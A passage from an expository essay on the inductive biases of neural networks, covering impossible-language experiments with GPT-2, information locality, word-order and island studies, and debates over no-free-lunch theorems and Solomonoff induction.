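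The networks also switched more gradually than the theory predicts. Near the switching point, each additional image shifts the odds from the colour rule towards the shape rule by 0.81 bits. A Bayesian learner choosing between those two rules would go from 1,000 to 1 for colour to 1,000 to 1 for shape within about 25 images, a narrow range if the switch comes at 1,000 images. The trained networks instead went through a period of relying partly on each feature. Marty and colleagues suggest that the networks learn hybrid rules, which the researchers' list of candidates left out. If so, the networks may still combine prior and evidence, but over a larger set of hypotheses than the model included.

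## Which languages language models find hard to learn

Researchers infer an ordinary language model's prior over grammars from how quickly it learns different languages, since nobody specifies that prior explicitly. Much of this work responds to a 2023 article in *The New York Times*, in which Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote that language models are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". They argued that such models can learn languages no human could acquire, and do so as easily as they learn real ones. Later experiments show that some artificial languages, mainly those in which neighbouring words poorly predict one another, are harder for small models to learn than real languages. It is much less clear whether the models' biases match people's.

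### What an impossible language tests

Linguists call a language impossible if no child could acquire it in the normal way. The standard examples have rules based on counting words, such as putting the negative after the third word of every sentence. Real languages have rules based on phrases instead, such as the English rule for forming questions.

A model with a hard limit against counting rules could never learn one, while a model with a soft bias against them would only learn them more slowly or be less accurate during training. Experimenters therefore compare performance throughout training, because a soft bias may not show in the final result.

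The outcome also matters for theories of human learning. Transformers have no built-in rules of grammar, so if they still learn real languages more easily than impossible ones, people might have the same preference without innate rules. If transformers learn both equally well, they are poor models of human learners and give no reason to doubt that rules of grammar are innate.

### Altered versions of English

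In *Mission*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) altered the sentences of BabyLM, a collection of English text roughly as large as the language a child hears. They trained GPT-2 small from scratch on each version five times, with different random seeds, and tracked its perplexity on 10,000 test sentences altered the same way. The control for each family of alterations was either unaltered English or English with the same extra markers in a natural or harmless place.

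| Alteration | Perplexity compared with the control |
|---|---|
| New random order for every sentence | Highest of all |
| One fixed order for each sentence length | Next highest |
| Fixed reordering within windows of 3, 5 or 10 tokens | Higher for wider windows |
| Every second token first, then the rest | Slightly higher |
| Whole sentence, or the part after a marker, reversed | Slightly higher |
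| Verb ending moved four tokens or four words to the right | Very slightly higher |

The last row concerns rules that require counting. In the control language, a marker for singular or plural directly follows the verb, as in "He clean S his very messy bookshelf". In the word-counting version, the marker comes four words later, as in "He clean his very messy bookshelf S". Perplexity hardly differed, so Kallini and colleagues measured the marker's surprisal, the model's loss on that token alone. The marker was least surprising in the control language, and leaving it out disturbed the control model's predictions most. Counting tokens was easier than counting words, presumably because GPT-2 processes text as tokens.

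All the models nevertheless learned where the marker goes. To find out how, the researchers ran each model on singular and plural versions of the same sentence, then copied internal values from the plural run into the singular run. Copying the values at the subject changed the predicted marker in early layers, and copying those at the last token before the marker changed it in later layers. The models with counting rules passed the subject's number along the same route as the control, but the control learned to do this sooner, after about 1,500 training steps. Counting rules of this kind are therefore in GPT-2's hypothesis space and can be learned through training, so any bias against them is soft.

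### Randomness, counting and distance

Higher perplexity on one language reveals a bias only if a perfect learner could have done equally well on both languages. Five different words can be arranged in 120 orders. If English allows only one of them, a random shuffle adds log₂ 120, or 6.9 bits, of uncertainty to the sentence, which no learner can remove. GPT-2's poor score on randomly shuffled text is therefore weak evidence about GPT-2's biases. A fixed reordering adds no such uncertainty, because anyone who knows the rule can restore the original sentence.

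Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, also object to the fixed shuffles. If sentences of five words follow one arbitrary order and sentences of six words another, the model has to learn a separate language for each length, which any theory predicts will be harder than learning one. They add that, by the no-free-lunch theorems, every learner must do badly on something, so failure on some strange language is unsurprising. They consider the successes more informative, because models learned reversed sentences and several other impossible languages almost as easily as English, as one would expect of a learner without human-like innate biases.

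Futrell and Mahowald reply that Bowers and Mitchell count only two impossible languages as harder than English, although all those tested were harder. Both sides describe the same curves correctly, because English was consistently ahead but its lead over the reversal and counting languages was small. This is enough to show a preference, but one much weaker than the boundary that Chomsky attributes to people.

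The lead over counting may not even be about counting. Hunter (2024), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, points out that the control marker stands next to the verb, while the counted marker stands four words away. The comparison therefore mixes two differences, counting and distance. Human languages contain many links between distant words, but those links depend on phrases instead of word counts. A fair test would move the marker away from the verb in both languages, as in these sentences:

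| Rule | First sentence | Second sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Four words after the verb | He clean the bookshelf with glee S | He clean it with a big S red broom |
| After the verb's object | He clean the bookshelf S with glee | He clean it S with a big red broom |

Generating a whole corpus with the phrase-based rule would require analyzing every sentence automatically, and some of those analyses would be disputed. Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, welcome Hunter's sentence pairs as candidates for new experiments and ask which models would show the asymmetry. Their response does not answer the objection to the original comparison. Distant markers may be harder for GPT-2 regardless of the rule that places them.

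Futrell and Mahowald also question whether a good model of human learning has to fail on impossible languages. In an experiment by Musso and colleagues (2003), people learned an impossible variant of Italian about as accurately and as quickly as the real language. Taken at face value, this means people would fail the test that critics set for models. Hunter's account allows for such results, since people might learn a simple counting rule with mental faculties other than those they use for language. The experiment is also part of the evidence that impossible languages engage different brain regions than real ones do. If so, the human limit applies to one faculty, and learning curves for a whole person or network might not show it.

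### Nine languages and six alterations

Results from English do not hold consistently in other languages. Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, trained GPT-2 on Wikipedia text in nine languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian, and on six altered versions of each. The real language had the lower average perplexity during training in 28 of the 54 comparisons, close to the 27 expected by chance (p = 0.892).

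This total combines alterations that had very different effects. Swapping neighbouring tokens made eight of the nine languages harder to learn. Reversing whole sentences, or exchanging the first and third tokens, made only two of the nine harder. In most comparisons the two curves nearly coincided, and counting which was lower gives a tiny gap as much weight as a large one. The experiment is good evidence against a general bias toward real languages over impossible ones, but it does not show that GPT-2 has no biases at all.

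Ziv and colleagues also looked for a boundary between all the real languages and all the impossible ones, but found none. Russian and Italian, and every altered version of them, were harder than any version of the other seven languages. *Anything Goes?* (2025) likewise reports that models have some human-like learning biases, but that their learning does not separate real from impossible languages when different languages are compared. This is a demanding test, because text in one language can be less predictable than text in another for reasons unrelated to whether people can learn it.

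Results for reversed text are particularly inconsistent. Kallini and colleagues found it slightly harder to learn than the control, while Ziv and colleagues often found it slightly easier. In *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), GPT-2 small had a final loss of 0.83 on natural text and 1.81 on reversed text, a far larger gap, but from only one training run per language. The experiments differ in their text, tokens and training settings. Ziv and colleagues acknowledge that such choices could change which language comes out as harder in their own comparisons, but argue that a sound method should not be so sensitive to them.

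Another weakness is that Kallini and colleagues ordered their languages from less to more impossible mostly by intuition. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) calls this ordering arbitrary because no count of violated rules or other measure supports it.

### Information locality

Kallini and colleagues suspected that the preference they had found was for information locality, the tendency of words that predict one another to stand close together. Someya, Svete and colleagues (2025), in *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models*, turned this idea into a measurement. The m-local entropy of a language is the average uncertainty about the next symbol for someone who sees only the m − 1 symbols before it:

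H_m = Σ_c P(c) × H(next symbol | c)

Here c runs over all contexts of m − 1 symbols, P(c) is how often each context occurs, and H is the entropy, or uncertainty, of what follows it.

Suppose a language has four words and each sentence consists of two pairs. Each pair is either "salt pepper" or "bread butter", chosen by a coin toss, so one possible sentence is "salt pepper bread butter". A listener who remembers only the previous word knows exactly what follows "salt" or "bread". After "pepper" or "butter", the sentence ends half the time and otherwise continues with "salt" or "bread", which leaves 1.5 bits of uncertainty. The 2-local entropy is the average of 0 and 1.5, or 0.75 bits.

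Exchanging the two middle words of every sentence turns the example into "salt bread pepper butter". After "salt", all four words are now equally likely, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. The uncertainty after "pepper" or "butter" is still 1.5 bits, so the 2-local entropy rises to 1.75 bits. The exchange makes prediction harder only for a listener who relies on nearby words. A listener with a perfect memory can predict as well as before, because each sentence still contains two coin tosses, or 2 bits.

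Someya and colleagues used this property to avoid the problem with random shuffles. They altered a corpus of about 200,000 newspaper sentences only in ways that a perfect learner could undo and that kept every sentence the same length. The 124 resulting corpora, including the original, therefore had the same total entropy but different local entropies. These are some of the values:

| Corpus | 2-local entropy | 4-local entropy |
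|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.67 | 2.92 |
| Sentences reversed | 6.98 | 2.98 |
| Every second word first, then the rest | 7.91 | 3.76 |
| Fixed shuffles in windows of three | 8.12 | 3.68 |
| Fixed shuffles in windows of seven | 8.47 | 4.03 |
| Fixed shuffle for each sentence length | 8.77 | 4.60 |

Small transformers and LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, were trained on every corpus, and both did worse on test sentences as local entropy increased. For each architecture, the 4-local entropy accounted for about 92 per cent of the variation in test loss between corpora.

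This helps to explain why reversal has so little effect in some experiments. Except at sentence boundaries, a word predicts the previous word as well, on average, as it predicts the next one, so reversing the text leaves its local entropy nearly unchanged. A language can therefore break many human grammatical patterns and still suit a network biased towards local patterns.

Shuffling natural text might also destroy some other property, so Someya and colleagues repeated the test on 225 artificial languages. These were generated by probabilistic finite-state automata, which move between a fixed number of states and emit a symbol at each move. The exact entropy of these languages is known, so they could subtract the loss that no learner can avoid. Both architectures again did worse on languages with higher local entropy. The transformers were consistently less accurate than the LSTMs on comparable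 languages.

These experiments are the most convincing evidence that language models have a soft bias towards some languages. The networks had the same hypothesis space for every corpus and could in principle have reached the same loss on all of them, yet their results correlated closely with local entropy. The evidence is correlational and does not identify the mechanism. The networks were also small and were trained on only about five million tokens of newspaper text, so they may have relied on short contexts more than large models do.

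People plausibly have a related bias toward locality, since limited memory makes it hard to connect distant words. But this bias would not explain why human grammars avoid counting. If a counting rule and a phrase-based rule place a marker equally far from its verb, a preference for short distances favors neither rule. Futrell and Mahowald identify a bias toward low sensitivity, which makes parity hard for transformers, as another bias that suits language, and they expect there to be more.

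### Word orders absent from the training text

Learning speed is an indirect measure of bias. Another approach is to remove the evidence that would settle a question and see which answer the model prefers. *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences* (Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld, August 2026) does this for phrases such as "two fluffy dogs". English speakers put the adjective nearest the noun, then the number, then words like "these". About 82 per cent of the languages in a sample of 576 have orders that follow the same grouping, whether the modifiers come before or after the noun. In laboratory experiments, people who have learned an artificial language with only one modifier per noun also tend to choose such orders when they first combine two.

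Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld took a 100-million-token sample of English Wikipedia and rewrote every sentence that gave a noun more than one modifier, such as "two" or "fluffy". Models trained on this text could learn from "two dogs" and "fluffy dogs", but the text never contained the two modifiers together. The researchers then compared the probabilities the models gave to both orders of the modifiers in 150 test phrases. Models with 52 million, 110 million and 350 million parameters gave the human-like order the higher probability in 76, 73 and 70 per cent of the phrases, against 50 per cent for guessing.

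One proposed explanation for the preference is that learners keep strongly associated words together. Adjectives are more strongly associated with particular nouns than numbers are, and numbers more than words like "these". The same ranking held in the training text, but the strength of these associations predicted the models' choice in only 52 to 54 per cent of test phrases, so the source of the preference is unknown.

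The models' preferences also differed from people's in some details. Models chose the usual order most consistently for combinations like "these two dogs", where the two smaller models did so 94 per cent of the time. They were least consistent for combinations like "these fluffy dogs", where people typically show the strongest preference. Some indirect evidence also remained in the training text. The filter did not count "the" as a modifier, so it left in phrases like "the two dogs", and a model that treats "these" like "the" could have learned from them. That would not explain the weak result for "these fluffy dogs", since phrases like "the fluffy dogs" remained too. The study shows, for English only, that a general learner can acquire a human-like preference without direct evidence. It does not show that people acquire it in the same way.

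### Islands

The most detailed case for a mismatch between language models and human learners concerns questions. In "What did the engineers say that humans need?", "what" is the object of "need", several words later. Linguists call "what" the filler and the empty place after "need" the gap. Some phrases, known as islands, cannot contain a gap whose filler is outside them, so English speakers reject "What did the engineers ignore the claim that humans need?", although its intended meaning is clear.

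The linguists Jeffrey Lidz and Katherine Howitt make this case in a commentary published with Futrell and Mahowald's *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (2026). They stress that the same islands constrain sentences that look quite different from questions. Speakers also reject "It is syntax that engineers ignore the claim that humans need" and "Syntax is easy for the engineers to ignore the claim that humans need". People behave as though a single restriction covers all these constructions, so that evidence about one is evidence about the others.

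Language models recognise many islands in questions, although less reliably than people. Lidz and Howitt argue that the models do not extend this knowledge across constructions, despite having far more text than any child. In *Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models* (2024), by Howitt and colleagues, further training on grammatical sentences of the "It was syntax that..." type made a model sensitive to islands in that construction, but made it lose its sensitivity to islands in the "easy to" construction. The model's inductive biases did not link the constructions as a human learner's seem to, though the results do not suggest that it was unable to represent a restriction common to both.

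Later models handle island constraints better than earlier ones but still make mistakes. In *What do RNN Language Models Learn about Filler-Gap Dependencies?* (2018), two LSTMs learned some island constraints, but neither learned that subjects are islands. According to *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026), large pretrained models capture various complex islands but miss known exceptions. In "Which paper did you file without reading?", for example, the gap after "reading" is acceptable only because there is another gap after "file". Models trained on 10 to 100 million words, which is closer to a child's experience, have failed to learn two standard kinds of island, though the tests were stricter. Children are sensitive to some islands by the age of three.

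On the other side, Boguraev and colleagues (2025) found that models partly reuse the same internal mechanisms for different filler-gap constructions, but Lidz and Howitt reply that these constructions look much alike on the surface. Futrell and Mahowald accept that models do not always generalise as people do, but treat this as a question for further research rather than a reason to dismiss the models.

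### Comparing the preferences with children's

In another commentary on Futrell and Mahowald's article, Ethan Wilcox and Elissa Newport describe experiments in which children were taught a language that violates common human patterns and changed it to fit those patterns. Models appear to prefer these patterns less strongly than children do. Children also make inconsistent input more regular, which models often fail to do. Adults generally fail to do this too, so researchers need to decide which human learners a model should resemble.

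The evidence that language models have soft biases is therefore stronger than the evidence that these biases resemble human ones. Reversible alterations to a language are enough to reveal a bias in a network. Comparing that bias with people's also requires knowing how hard a child would find the same altered languages, and Kallini and Potts point out that raising children on impossible languages would be deeply unethical. Adults in short experiments already speak a language, which may influence what they learn.

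Kallini and Potts propose redesigning models until they better separate the clearest cases of possible and impossible languages, then asking which changes helped. They see results where models and people disagree as useful for this. One of the first changes they suggest is limiting memory. A transformer has nearly perfect access to long stretches of earlier text, and reducing that access might strengthen its preference for local patterns and bring that preference closer to the human one.

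## The argument that every soft bias rests on a hard one

Futrell and Mahowald argue that linguists were wrong to think inductive bias "has to come from restrictions on the learner's hypothesis space". They rely partly on Wilson's account of soft biases in deep learning. The linguists Heinz and Rawski, who reject the contrast between hard limits and soft preferences, object in a 2026 commentary that Wilson's soft biases are hidden hard ones. The hard biases they list are a fixed class of computable hypotheses, a fixed description-length prior tied to the architecture, a choice of basic operations for writing descriptions, and assumptions that examples are independent and losses bounded. They add that a bias is justified only if it matches the tasks the learner will face, and that supposedly domain-general biases turn out to be specific to some domain.

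The dispute conflates three questions: whether every learner has limits, whether those limits explain why learners differ in what they learn, and whether anything justifies a given preference. Futrell and Mahowald's reply answers the first fairly well and the second partly. It does little to address the third, where the objection is strongest, although hard limits need justifying as much as soft preferences do.

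### A fixed class of computable hypotheses

A network can represent only computable functions, those that some program can calculate. Futrell and Mahowald accept this limit but call it trivial because every possible learner has it. Their reply answers the claim as stated, since a limit that two learners share cannot explain why they learn different things from the same data.

An argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam strengthens the claim. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) presents a short version of the proof. For any program that reads a sequence of bits and gives a probability for the next one, we can build a sequence by always adding the bit to which the program gives the lower probability, or either bit if the probabilities are equal. This sequence is computable, because generating it only requires running the program at each step. Yet the program never gives the correct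 next bit a probability above one half, however much of the sequence it has read.

Every learner that runs on a computer therefore has a hard limit even among computable patterns. The proof constructs a separate sequence to defeat each learner, so such limits could in principle explain differences between learners. But there is no reason to expect anything like these purpose-built sequences in human languages.

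Other limits matter more in practice. A transformer with a fixed number of layers probably cannot track the result of a long series of rearrangements in one pass, whereas a recurrent network can, because it updates a running result at every step. This difference in limits would explain a difference in what the two networks learn. Futrell and Mahowald's broader claim, that the hard limits of large networks matter less than the soft constraints inside them, is therefore empirical. The random-label experiments support it for image classifiers, but it does not hold for every task.

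### Fixed in advance, but not hard

Heinz and Rawski seem to count a description-length prior as hard because someone has to fix it before the data come in, but that is true of every prior. The soft learner in the three-bit example also started from a fixed prior. That prior excluded no function, and the learner dropped the most probable one as soon as a label contradicted it. Futrell and Mahowald complain that their critics' usage makes the terms trivial, and the complaint is fair on this point.

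Independent examples and bounded losses are conditions for the prior-weighted bound that Wilson uses, not biases of the learner. A network trains in the same way whether or not its examples are independent. If they are not, the guarantee may fail, but the network's preferences stay the same. This part of the objection, which Futrell and Mahowald do not answer, still weakens one use of Wilson's argument, because language models meet neither condition and the later bounds that work around this problem give weaker guarantees.

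Heinz and Rawski make a better point about such assumptions when, citing Dana Angluin's 1988 work, they note a trade-off between restricting the hypotheses, restricting how data can arrive, and allowing the learner unlimited time and memory. Under Gold's theorem, for example, a learner facing a hostile teacher needs a much tighter limit on possible languages than one that hears random sentences. Favourable data may partly explain why a learner succeeds with a very large hypothesis space, and a theory of learning should account for this.

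Futrell and Mahowald propose that language models are biased towards low sensitivity and information locality. The commentary also objects that these biases depend on the model and the task, and are ultimately hard. They do depend on the model, since recurrent networks learn parity easily and transformers struggle with it. But they are soft, because transformers learn parity on short strings when they have enough examples and training, and the networks that did worse on shuffled text had the same hypothesis space as those trained on the original.

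Heinz and Rawski argue against Wilson by quoting a paper he wrote with Goldblum and colleagues. The quoted passage says that the design of the architecture is largely what makes solutions that generalise "more easily accessible". Heinz and Rawski omit the rest of the sentence, where Goldblum and colleagues explain that such solutions occupy a greater volume in the loss landscape and contrast this with selection by the optimiser. Goldblum and colleagues were therefore describing a soft bias of the architecture and did not concede a hard one.

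### Domain-general biases

Futrell and Mahowald call a learner domain-general if its biases do not confine it to language, which is the usual sense in cognitive science. Transformers qualify because they also learn to classify photographs and predict the motion of objects. Heinz and Rawski apply a stricter test, under which every bias is specific to some range of tasks because any bias that helps with some tasks must hurt with others. Each side is right by its own definition. Futrell and Mahowald also allow that some human biases may be innate and specific to language, so their position does not require every bias to be general.

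They do not answer the part of the objection that the stricter test raises. Heinz and Rawski cite David Wolpert, who proved some of the best-known no-free-lunch theorems, for the view that a bias is justified only to the extent that it matches the distribution of tasks. Nobody knows that distribution, so Heinz and Rawski argue that the compressibility of language data does not justify a particular preference for compressible hypotheses unless someone specifies how the two match.

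### No free lunch on 19 values

Ebtekar and colleagues show why the match cannot come from the data. In their example, inputs and outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 18, and arithmetic wraps around so that 19 counts as 0. A learner knows that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and must predict f(0).

The three examples fix three values and leave the other 16 free, so 19^16 functions fit, or about 288 quintillion. Exactly 19^15 of them give each of the 19 possible values of f(0). A learner that gives every function the same prior probability has therefore learned nothing about f(0), or about any other input outside the examples.

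The functions f(x) = x and f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) fit the values at 4, 8 and 11 equally well, because the product is zero at those points. Most people would guess the first, which predicts 0 at x = 0. The second predicts −352, which is 9 modulo 19. Restricting the hypothesis space can settle the prediction, but which prediction it gives depends on the restriction chosen.

| Hypothesis space | Functions in it | Functions that fit | Prediction for f(0) |
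|---|---|---|---|
| All functions | 19^19, about 2 × 10^24 | 19^16 | Every value equally often |
| Polynomials up to x³ | 130,321 | 19 | Every value once |
| Straight lines, a₁x + a₀ | 361 | 1 | 0 |
| x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀ | 361 | 1 | 9 |

The class of polynomials excludes nearly every function but still does not help predict f(0). The two classes of 361 functions give definite but different predictions. The standard guarantee for a finite class gives no reason to prefer one over the other, because it depends only on the number of functions. It requires the learner to choose the class before seeing the examples, and Ebtekar and colleagues built the last class from the examples. But someone who had happened to choose that class beforehand would have the same guarantee as someone who had chosen straight lines.

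That guarantee concerns only the gap between training error and error on new data. A small class protects against overfitting, but if it contains no good approximation to the true function, the learner will fit even the training data badly once there are enough examples. Ebtekar and colleagues write that a learner with a soft preference over a universal hypothesis space can always fit the data, but may overfit unless that preference suits the problem.

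Choosing a soft prior raises the same difficulty as choosing a class. Suppose a learner divides half of its prior probability equally among the 361 straight lines and the other half equally among all 19^19 functions. After the three examples, it gives f(x) = x a probability of 95 per cent. A second learner that favours the last class in the table to the same degree gives 95 per cent to the function with f(0) = 9. Neither learner excludes any function, and the examples cannot show which started with the better prior. Heinz and Rawski are right that a soft bias needs support from outside the data, but a restrictive grammar needs such support too.

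Past success alone does not provide that support. Ebtekar and colleagues treat a series of learning problems as one larger problem in which each solved problem is an example. The same counting then applies, so the solved problems give no information about the next one unless the learner already favours some series over others.

Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with evolution. Each creature in a population computes one function, and only those that give the right answer survive each day. Suppose the right answer is always x, and the inputs on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11. If the population began with every function in equal numbers, only one survivor in 19 will answer correctly on the fourth day. If half of the original creatures had instead computed straight-line functions, with each line equally common, about 95 per cent of the survivors would answer correctly. Selection can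 strengthen an existing bias, but it cannot produce one from a uniform population. They think that real evolution began with such a bias, because molecules form simple computing machines more readily than complicated ones.

### Solomonoff induction

Ray Solomonoff proposed a general answer in 1964. His learner considers every program in some programming language and favours short ones. If we write a program by tossing a coin for each bit, we get any particular program of L bits with probability 2^(−L). The prior probability of a sequence is the chance that the output of such a random program begins with it. The learner then predicts the next bit with Bayes' rule. If a 100-bit program and a 110-bit program both reproduce the data so far, the shorter one has 1,024 times as much weight.

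The method has a strong guarantee. Call Solomonoff's mixture M, and let ν be a rival predictor whose program has L bits. Because M includes ν with a weight of at least 2^(−L), every sequence x satisfies

M(x) ≥ 2^(−L) × ν(x)

If we measure loss as −log₂ of the probability assigned to the data, M's total loss can exceed ν's by at most L bits. For example, if ν has a 1,000-bit program, M's total loss is at most 1,000 bits higher, however long the sequence is.

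No one can run Solomonoff's method exactly, because that would require knowing which programs will ever produce more output. Putnam's argument implies that any computable substitute must fail on some computable sequence. A program can compute successive approximations to Solomonoff's predictions, but Sterkenburg notes that a later approximation need not be more accurate than an earlier one.

The prior also depends on the programming language. One language might express f(x) = x very briefly, while another might have a built-in instruction for the cubic function that gives 9. A translator lets programs in one language run in the other, so the length of the shortest program changes by no more than the length of the translator. Advocates often cite this result, the invariance theorem, to show that the choice of language does not matter much.

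The invariance theorem is reassuring only when there is a lot of data. A translator of 1,000 bits is negligible for a sequence of a billion bits. But in the 19-value problem, a learner that guesses uniformly loses only 12.7 bits in total on the three examples, so a guarantee that allows 13 extra bits is useless. Heinz and Rawski accuse Wilson of using the theorem to hide a choice of basic operations, and Sterkenburg's analysis supports their concern. If we fix the sequence and then choose the languages, the difference in complexity can be as large as we like.

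### Simplicity relative to what is already known

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that simplicity has no absolute measure and propose measuring it relative to an information vantage point, which is everything the observer already has access to. For example, how accessible the text of *Hamlet* is depends on what the reader already has. Someone can specify the text by writing it out, giving a compressed file, or giving a short command that downloads it, but a reader who owns a copy needs only the title.

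In the formal version, programs can access a store of background information, such as a snapshot of the web, and the prior favours programs that are short given that access. If the store already contains a suitable programming language, a program need only point to it, so the initial choice of language matters much less.

Their main theorem limits any rival's advantage over this learner in total loss to the information about the data that the rival's code contains and the store lacks, plus a constant that depends on the reference computer. A program with next year's sports results written into it would easily outperform the learner at predicting them, but no algorithm can produce those results without that information. In the 19-value problem, a short program can select f(x) = x after the first example, but selecting the cubic function before the third example would require extra information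 equivalent to the missing examples.

This gives a reason to prefer accessible hypotheses without assuming that the world is simple. But the guarantee is only comparative. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that the learner may predict badly, in which case no realistic alternative would do much better. The ranking of hypotheses also now depends on the observer instead of the language, since two people with different background information will rank them differently. And because the learner has unlimited computing time, the theorem does not show that a transformer trained by gradient descent has a similar preference. Ebtekar and colleagues call the evidence for that preliminary. Wide networks are known to be biased towards functions that narrow networks can compute, but Ebtekar and colleagues leave open whether this bias extends to short programs in general.

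### Whether real data share the preference

Goldblum and colleagues think the no-free-lunch theorems have little bearing on how people should build models, because the theorems weight all data sets equally. This amounts to assuming that labels are random. In their own version of the theorem, they prove that with enough random labels, no classifier of limited size can do appreciably better than guessing, even on the labels it was fitted to. Learning fails because random labels cannot be compressed. They argue that real data are compressible and that networks favour compressible patterns.

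To test the second half of this claim, they generated number sequences from formulas that combine the number 2 and the position i using addition, multiplication and whole-number division. The formula (2 + i) × i, for example, gives 0, 3, 8, 15. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave a sequence roughly exponentially less probability as the shortest formula for it grew longer. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, gave simple sequences more probability than much smaller versions did. GPT-3 could have learned this preference from its training text, so they also generated strings of ten binary symbols from GPT-2 models with random weights. Repetitive strings were much more common than irregular ones.

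They also dispute the idea that someone must know the right bias for a task in advance. Suppose a researcher tries 100 million different learners and keeps the one with the lowest error on 20,000 held-out examples. By their calculation, the winner's error on new data will almost certainly be within 3.4 percentage points of its held-out error. This is a good practical answer when new examples come from the same source as the held-out ones. It does not guarantee that any of the learners will have low error, and if every labelling were equally likely, none would, on average, beat guessing on new examples.

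Ebtekar and colleagues do not dispute the evidence that real data and networks share a preference. They ask what the complexity is measured relative to, and why the match should continue. Goldblum and colleagues rely on past success, which by the counting argument does not determine what the next problem will look like. How much this objection matters depends on the goal. Explaining why networks have done well on existing data requires only that those data had the structure the networks favour, but justifying trust in the same preference on a new kind of problem requires a further assumption.

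### What an appeal to simplicity explains

Sterkenburg doubts that Solomonoff induction provides such a justification. The method is reliable on every computable pattern because it gives each one some positive probability, and any other positive weighting would also achieve this. Eventual success therefore comes from the prior's support, while its mass affects how quickly the learner succeeds, since the learner can incur more bits of loss on a pattern with a smaller weight. Speed matters a great deal to a child or a network because their data is limited. But a preference for short programs brings speed only if the patterns that occur have short programs in the chosen language.

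Sterkenburg also thinks it is uninformative to describe neural networks as approximations of Solomonoff induction, because any computable learning method counts as one under some choice of programming language and limit on computing time. He applies this objection to Mingard and colleagues' finding that random networks favour functions with low Lempel-Ziv complexity. He considers the finding interesting and possibly significant, but only as a starting point, because calling the networks' prior an approximation of a universal prior does not show which data it suits.

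Sterkenburg and colleagues found no theorem connecting the simplicity of a single function to generalisation, and they also object to the word "simplicity". The classical theorem about small classes holds even when the functions in the class are complicated, as in the last class in the table. The functions sin(αx), on the other hand, have only one adjustable number, α, but their VC dimension is infinite. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that newer accounts, when they call a small norm or a short description simplicity, use the word in place of the theorem that older accounts relied on.

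Compression bounds are a partial exception, because they attach a guarantee to an individual function. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that these bounds are tight only when functions that fit the data have short descriptions under the chosen prior, and that whether they do depends on the learning problem. For a trained and compressed network, researchers can measure the description length, so the guarantee needs no general claim that the world is simple. Why short functions fit so many real data sets remains unexplained.

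The most promising explanation they discuss is also the least general. Researchers can identify the structure of one kind of data and show that a network's preference suits it. They need not assume that the whole world is simple, or appeal to simplicity at all. Robert Batterman and James Woodward attempted this for photographs in 2025. They argued that photographs have characteristic correlations between pixels and statistical patterns that recur across scales, and that deep networks are well suited to finding such structure.

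Someya and colleagues partly do the same for language in their work on information locality. Their measure describes the text itself and predicts how well networks learn it. For one bias and some small networks, it specifies the match between preference and data that Heinz and Rawski say is missing.
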